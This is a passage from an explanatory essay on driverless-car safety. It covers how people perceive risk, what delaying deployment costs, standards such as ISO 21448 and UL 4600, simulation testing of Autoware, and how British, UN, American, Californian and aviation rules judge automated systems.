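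Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* treats Koopman's careful and competent driver, a figure that also appears in law, as a stronger standard than the attentive driver. The stronger standard is also harder to apply fairly, because after a crash it is easy to name a speed that would have prevented it, and nobody has published how fast the parents on that street were driving. Both comparisons can be sound. Waymo's car probably did the child less harm than an ordinary driver at the same speed would have, and it was probably going faster than a good driver should.

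### Whether it is a bias to mind strange errors more

Skeptic attributes much of the alarm about driverless cars to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A robotaxi that hits a child makes national news, while most of the roughly 100 Americans who die on the roads each day get little attention outside their own town. This difference in coverage could easily lead people to overestimate how often driverless cars crash. But the heuristic doesn't explain why someone who knows the crash rates might still mind one kind of crash more than another.

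The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised his work on perceived risk in *Science* in 1987. In one study, several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Experts put motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th, whereas students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. Slovic and his colleagues found that two qualities explained much of how people rated hazards. One was dread, which is higher for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or involuntary. The other was unfamiliarity, which is higher for hazards that are new or hard to observe. A driverless car is unfamiliar, and its passenger has no control over it.

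Slovic saw some sense in these reactions. People who ranked nuclear power first often knew that it killed few people in a normal year, but were thinking about what might happen in a bad one. He also argued that even a small accident in a new technology may be a signal that worse is coming, while a train wreck may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, because trains are familiar.

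Poornima Madhavan and colleagues came closest to testing strange errors directly. In two experiments published in 2006, people searched for targets on a screen with the help of an automated aid. For some participants, the aid made mistakes only on difficult trials. For others, it missed targets that were easy for a person to see, either in addition to those mistakes or instead of them. The people who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less, overruled it more often on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall as a result.

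That looks like a bias, and it led to worse results in the experiment. The participants reasoned as they would about a colleague, a habit that also misleads people about language models. But the inference is clearly wrong only when there is a record to check it against. Someone who knows only that a car drove through a row of cones would be unwise to assume that it handles everything else well.

Other experiments suggest that people don't always judge machines more harshly. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers worried that the public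 would react too weakly to faults in such cars. Their result concerns cars with shared control, however, not driverless cars.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues published experiments in 2025 in which participants judged crashes that were another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of a driverless car more liable than a human driver in the same position, partly because they thought more about what the driverless car might have done to avoid the crash. This judgment is harder to defend, and it matters in practice because other people ran into the Waymo in both fatal crashes described earlier.

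People also demand very safe driverless cars because they rate their own driving highly, which has nothing to do with strange errors. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon describes a survey of 3,000 Americans that he, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2021. About a thousand people estimated how many accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did. Ninety-three per cent said at least 10 per cent, and most said two thirds or more. The better people thought they drove, the safer they wanted a driverless car to be. Those who rated themselves 10 per cent safer than average were content with a car that was equally safe, while those who rated themselves 70 to 95 per cent safer wanted a car that would eliminate about 90 per cent of accidents.

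Those answers could be right, because a few bad drivers can raise the average number of crashes. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven. The average is two, so nine out of ten drivers are safer than average, and crashes would halve if everybody drove like them. But the researchers also asked another thousand people to rank themselves against other drivers, and only half of drivers can be in the better half. Over 80 per cent put themselves there, and most thought they were better than three quarters of drivers. At least some of the demand for near-perfect cars comes from overconfidence. The survey doesn't show that people would relax their demands if the cars made more humanlike mistakes.

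### Reasons that are not bias

Careful people can reduce their risk below the average by never driving drunk, staying off the roads late on Saturday night and keeping away from weaving cars. An error that nobody can foresee takes some of that control away. Suppose your risk as a driver is half the average. A driverless car that is 30 per cent safer than average would increase your risk by 40 per cent (0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4), so refusing to ride in it would be rational. A car that is 80 per cent safer than average would cut your risk by 60 per cent (0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4). The loss of control justifies demanding much more than a slight improvement on the average, but a large enough improvement makes up for it.

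Bonnefon also points out that if driverless cars kill five people where human drivers would have killed seven, some of the five might have survived if they had been driving themselves. Their families could fairly blame the switch for their deaths. But any change in road safety that isn't an improvement for everybody has victims of this kind, and so does making no change, because other people would die instead.

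Unlike passengers, pedestrians and cyclists don't choose to be exposed to the risks of a driverless car. In 2024, 38 per cent of the people who died on American roads were outside a car or truck, up from 20 per cent in 1996. Bonnefon gives the example of a car overtaking a bicycle. Passing a little closer to the cyclist makes the car slightly safer from oncoming traffic and the cyclist slightly less safe. One driver's habit hardly matters, but if the software in tens of thousands of cars makes the same choice, it will noticeably change the number of cyclists killed each year. Bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some cars, shift risk to pedestrians more obviously. The European Union eventually banned them after a British study in 1996 estimated that they killed two or three more pedestrians a year.

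Human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without their consent, so lack of consent counts against driverless cars only if they increase the risk to people outside the car. The objection would still apply to a company whose cars had an excellent average safety record but protected their passengers at the expense of everyone else. Waymo's evidence suggests that its cars reduce the risk to people outside. In the company's peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and those that injured a cyclist were 82 per cent less frequent.

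### What it costs to wait

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, each year of delay in allowing them means more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, tries to estimate how many. It compares a policy of allowing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Since nobody knew how fast the cars would spread or improve, Kalra and Groves ran the comparison for hundreds of possible futures. In the long run, the 10 per cent policy saved more lives in every one, in some cases over half a million more.

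The direct benefit of a car that is only slightly safer is small. Suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of American driving, which would otherwise account for a tenth of the 36,640 road deaths in 2025. If the cars were 10 per cent safer, they would save about 370 lives a year, and if they were 90 per cent safer, about 3,300. Most of the benefit of starting early must therefore come from reaching the safer car sooner, or from having more driverless cars on the road by the time it arrives. That depends on whether experience on the road makes the cars better, which the repeated school bus and closed-lane failures put in doubt.

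The 10 per cent threshold is also impractical as a rule, because it would take billions of miles of driving to confirm that a car caused 10 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. A regulator who tried to apply it would be guessing, and might approve a car that was more dangerous than a human driver. One terrible failure by a car that had barely passed could turn the public against much safer ones. Bonnefon adds that people may travel more when they don't have to drive. In his example, cars that kill five people per billion miles instead of seven would still raise yearly deaths from seven to ten if everyone travelled twice as far.

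Road deaths also fall for reasons other than driverless cars. The United States had about 2,600 fewer in 2025 than in 2024, and driverless cars did far too little of the driving to explain the drop. Devices that stop drunk people from starting a car, or that limit its speed, could save many more lives without trusting a neural network with the steering, but governments have been slow to require those as well.

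Kalra and Groves were writing about cars that might one day be 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars have already passed the 75 per cent mark for injury crashes, though this hasn't been shown for deaths, so even Kalra and Groves's stricter policy would give little reason to keep these cars off the streets where they have that record. Waymo's record doesn't show that another company's cars are safe, so for cars without their own record, the choice is still between waiting for evidence and guessing.

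## What safety standards and the law require besides a low crash rate

In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways even though the company's cars have about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had relied on this record in earlier disputes. The ban reflects the view that a low error rate is not enough, which engineers had written into their safety standards years earlier.

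*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions of safety that carmakers use. ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable by society's moral standards. The standard covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or code that departs from its design. But a network can fail to recognise a row of cones without any malfunction, so carmakers needed a second standard.

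### Known and unknown hazards

That standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a car works as built but its abilities or its specification fall short. Developers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them:

- Known and safe: a red light, if the car has stopped reliably at red lights in tests.
- Known and hazardous: a flooded road, if engineers have learned that the car slows down but doesn't stop.
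- Unknown and hazardous: an arrangement of cones that nobody has thought of and that the car would drive through.
- Unknown and safe: a carnival float that nobody has tested, if the car would stop behind it anyway.

The aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is reasonable. Developers can fix a known hazard or keep the car away from it, but they have to search for the unknown ones.

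A closed freeway lane is an unknown hazard until a car drives into one or a tester thinks of it. It then moves to the known hazardous group, and engineers look for the "triggering condition", the circumstance that brings out the dangerous behaviour, and for the underlying shortcoming. The software may be unable to recognise the closure, which is a performance insufficiency. Or the designers may never have decided what the car should do when avoiding another hazard would take it through the cones, which is an insufficiency of specification. Waymo's June recall report described one failure of each kind.

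The engineers can then change the software or remove freeways from the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend it to drive. If they change the software, they have to test it. Suppose they try five cone spacings, four speeds, three kinds of lighting and three levels of traffic, which makes 180 cases. If the car passes them all, those cases become known and safe. They don't include a closure where a lorry has knocked over half the cones, so engineers have to judge whether the tested cases are similar enough to cover it. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, so its June fix did not cover enough cases.

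Koopman and Widen object to ISO 21448 mainly because it presumes developers can reduce the risk to a reasonable level before the first release. The standard allows for later improvements, but if a car faces a very large number of rare hazards, developers may not find enough of them in time.

### Safety cases

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles published in 2020, puts more weight on what happens after release. Koopman originated it, according to the biographical note in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). It calls for the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

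For closed lanes, a developer's safety argument might make the broad claim that the car will not endanger people working behind the cones. Two narrower claims could support it, that the car's sensors and networks detect a closure early enough and that a separate checking layer rejects any path through it. Suppose tests show that detection fails at one closure in 1,000 and that the checking layer misses one bad path in 1,000. The developer can claim a combined failure rate of one in a million only if the two fail independently. If the checking layer relies on the same network to see the cones, both may fail together, and the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. A reviewer can spot that gap in the argument before anyone is hurt, whereas a crash count would reveal it only afterwards.

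The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims are true on real roads. A suitable indicator here would be the number of times cars enter a closed lane per thousand closures they pass. If this number is higher than the rate assumed in the safety case, the developer has to correct the argument as well as the software.

UL 4600 leaves the developer to define "safe", so a company could choose a definition that suits its car. A safety case also doesn't solve Boiten's problem that engineers can't check a neural network part by part. The evidence that a network recognises cones will still be statistical, but the safety case shows which claims depend on that evidence.

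ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for learned components and treats training data as part of the design. Developers have to specify what the data must contain, look for gaps and wrong labels, and explain why the rest of the car can tolerate the errors the network still makes. They also have to keep monitoring the network once it is in use. As an example of a gap, Koopman and Widen describe training data that include too few people in yellow clothing. A network trained on such data may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker, or even as a person. The specification sets no maximum error rate, and developers can find only the gaps that somebody thinks to look for.

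### The University of Michigan's test

Developers write their own safety cases, so outside tests are a useful check on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that existing standards concentrate on the car's own systems and neglect its effect on surrounding traffic. The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, designed two tests that need no knowledge of how the software works. They tried both on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and reported the results in *Part II* (2026).

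The first test resembles a driving exam and covers 14 competencies, such as following another car or turning left across traffic. The researchers set the difficulty of cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, by measuring how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 real examples. They left out cases that required harder braking than any of those drivers managed. They ran every case three times in simulation, and a single collision meant failing the competency.

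Autoware passed six of the 14. It stopped correctly at traffic lights and never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but in 79 per cent of runs it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere. It failed the left turn across traffic because it had collisions in 2.6 per cent of runs.

The second test estimates the software's crash rate in simulated city traffic. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that a realistic simulation would take too long, so the researchers made the other drivers behave dangerously more often and then corrected for it. For example, if a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters on real roads but one in ten in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, because the simulation made the cut-in 1,000 times as common.

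After about 3,500 laps of the test route, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles. The average human driver in their comparison crashes once every 333,000 miles, about a thousandth as often. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, May 2025) had already reported the same crash rate for Autoware, so the estimate does not describe the latest version.

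The simulated traffic also revealed faults that the researchers had not thought to test for. At a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck while planning a path around a car that had edged in, but only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also took its right of way when other drivers were plainly not going to stop, which caused several crashes. In a third case, it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights. The developers already knew of this limitation, which was listed in Autoware's manual.

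This kind of test can find bad interactions with other traffic, but in this form it would miss many of the errors that make neural networks seem strange. The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, so it could not mistake a person for a bicycle or overlook a row of cones. They also limited the test to daylight, fair weather and roads with a 30 mph limit. A simulation can produce new combinations of the things its builders included, but it can't test how a car responds to a police traffic break if nobody has modelled one.

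Passing is also weak evidence about rare errors. Autoware completed 150 runs with a pedestrian on a crosswalk without a collision. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it would hit fewer than about 2 per cent of such pedestrians (3/150), and only in similar simulated conditions. The test is much better at exposing a bad system before it reaches the road than at confirming that a system is good. The results are also of little use for judging commercial cars. The researchers say Autoware may not match Waymo, and the Tesla they tried on a real track passed all ten of its test cases, though these covered only two competencies.

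### Koopman and Widen's wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen think a car could have a lower total risk than human drivers and still not be acceptably safe. They would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, and an acceptable level of total risk would usually be only one of them.

A car with a low crash rate must still not drive negligently. Koopman and Widen describe a driver-assistance system that was recalled because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They imagine a study showing that this reduces rear-end collisions and so improves safety overall. The car would still break the law, and if it hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected, the company could be liable for negligence. A court would consider how the car drove on that occasion, just as it could find a surgeon with an excellent record negligent in one operation.

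A car also must not shift risk unfairly from one group to another. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, total road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die afterwards, 40 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10.

Their evidence that robotaxis already shift risk in this way is weaker. They note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents San Francisco's fire department reported happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. But they also say the district is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so more incidents would happen there even if robotaxis behaved the same way in every district.

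The definition also covers patterns of losses, including a failure to deal with a trend once it has appeared. Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses and closed lanes therefore counts against the company, even though none of the cars hit anyone. A company that can't correct a minor fault it knows about may also struggle with a severe one.

These constraints give only limited support to the argument about strange errors. A car can be negligent or unfair in familiar ways, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the kinds of mistakes they list. The constraint on recurring faults supports the argument most, because one program repeats its mistake in every car that runs it.

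The definition is also hard to apply when constraints conflict. The car that doubles pedestrian deaths would save 50 lives overall but kill 20 more pedestrians. Koopman and Widen say that whether to accept it is a choice for society, but they don't offer a rule for making that choice.

### What extra requirements cost

Whether delaying a new car causes or prevents crashes depends on how safe the car turns out to be. Suppose a six-month safety review keeps a new company's cars off the road when they would have driven 100 million miles. At the human benchmark for Waymo's cities, human drivers would have about 380 injury crashes over that distance. If the new cars would have had 80 per cent fewer, the review leads to about 300 more injury crashes. If they would have crashed twice as often as people, it prevents about 380.

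If the review could reliably tell good cars from dangerous ones, a regulator who considered only those six months should skip the review only if the chance that the cars are good is above about 56 per cent (380 / 684). The case for the review is stronger over a longer period, because a dangerous fleet could keep causing crashes after the six months.

The drawbacks also depend on the kind of requirement. Monitoring and reporting cause little delay because they can go on while the cars carry passengers. California's ban has a more direct drawback because it sends Waymo's cars onto surface streets, where human drivers crash more often per mile than on freeways. But Waymo has not published enough freeway data to show that its cars are safer than human drivers there, so nobody knows whether the ban will cause more crashes than it prevents.

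### How the law judges a driverless car

Lawmakers have chosen different tests, and some apply before a car goes on the road while others apply afterwards.

| Law | Main test | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | As safe as careful and competent human drivers, or safer | Before authorisation and during use |
| United Nations regulation on automated driving | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards |
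| American defect law | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | After the car is on the road |
| California's permits | No "imminent hazard to public safety", among other conditions | Before driverless service and during it |

The British Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. A car that was safer than the average driver only because the average includes drunk drivers could meet the second aim but fail the first. The Act separately requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, so it also covers a car that breaks the law without hitting anything. In 2025 the government expected to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

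The UN rules use almost the same words about the driver. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that countries adopted them on 24 June 2026 in two identical versions. One falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the European Union and Japan, recognise each other's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China and does not provide for mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start bringing the rules into their own law, but can decline if they give a reason.

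The rules are not yet in force under the 1958 agreement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected start date about a month after the vote, but an official of the working party that drafted the rules told AFP to expect January 2027. The later date fits the six months the agreement normally allows for objections.

Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, pass audits of how they manage safety, and report on how their cars perform in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on these requirements than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits systems whose failures nobody can list in advance, but it leaves much to the reviewers' judgement.

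It also leaves open how to measure a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would let manufacturers use a model of a reference driver, a list of expected behaviours, or both, without presuming either is better. The choice of method could decide a case like the Santa Monica collision, where the car compared well with Waymo's model of an attentive driver but fell short of Koopman's account of careful behaviour.

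American federal law requires no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and Chen and Shladover point out that none of those standards governs how driving software behaves. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that this was still true in May 2026. NHTSA can instead act when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, which usually means a fault it can connect to a pattern of incidents. Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically considered whether the vehicle reduces risk overall. Waymo could therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have to recall its whole fleet. Defect law deals well with strange errors that recur but offers little protection against their first occurrence.

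California partly fills that gap with permits. Chen and Shladover describe three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. The state can restrict a permit without waiting for a crash. In 2023 it suspended all of Cruise's driverless driving. In 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars only from freeways, where Waymo still tests with specialists at the wheel. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable for its decision, and the coverage includes no figure for "reliably", so Waymo may not know how much evidence will be enough.

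### Aviation's stricter rules

For large passenger aircraft, American and European rules require any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators roughly calculated this figure from the record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused around a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity, so they limited each one to once in a billion hours.

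Human drivers fall far short of this standard. In the cities where Waymo operates, they are in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways. At an average of 30 mph, that is one every 1.5 million hours, nearly seven times the rate that aviation allows for all of an aircraft's systems combined. This rate overstates drivers' own failures, because it includes crashes that other people cause. A stricter limit also makes sense for aircraft, because a failure can kill hundreds of people at once, whereas a car can usually stop when something goes wrong.

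Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so regulators judge its software by how engineers developed and checked it. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, engineers of the most critical programs must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also show that their tests exercise each decision in the code. A neural network can meet this testing rule very easily, because the same few lines of arithmetic process every image. But its behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers can't trace a single weight to a requirement.

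Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has been working on a substitute it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance would have developers justify their training data, show how well the network handles data it has not seen, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. The guidance starts with systems that assist or work alongside people, and covers only networks that stop learning before approval. The American regulator's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes networks fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and recommends gaining experience with less critical uses first.

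Aviation regulators can be this cautious while they work out how to approve a neural network, because existing aircraft are already very safe. Applying the same limit to driverless cars would leave the driving to people, who don't meet it either.
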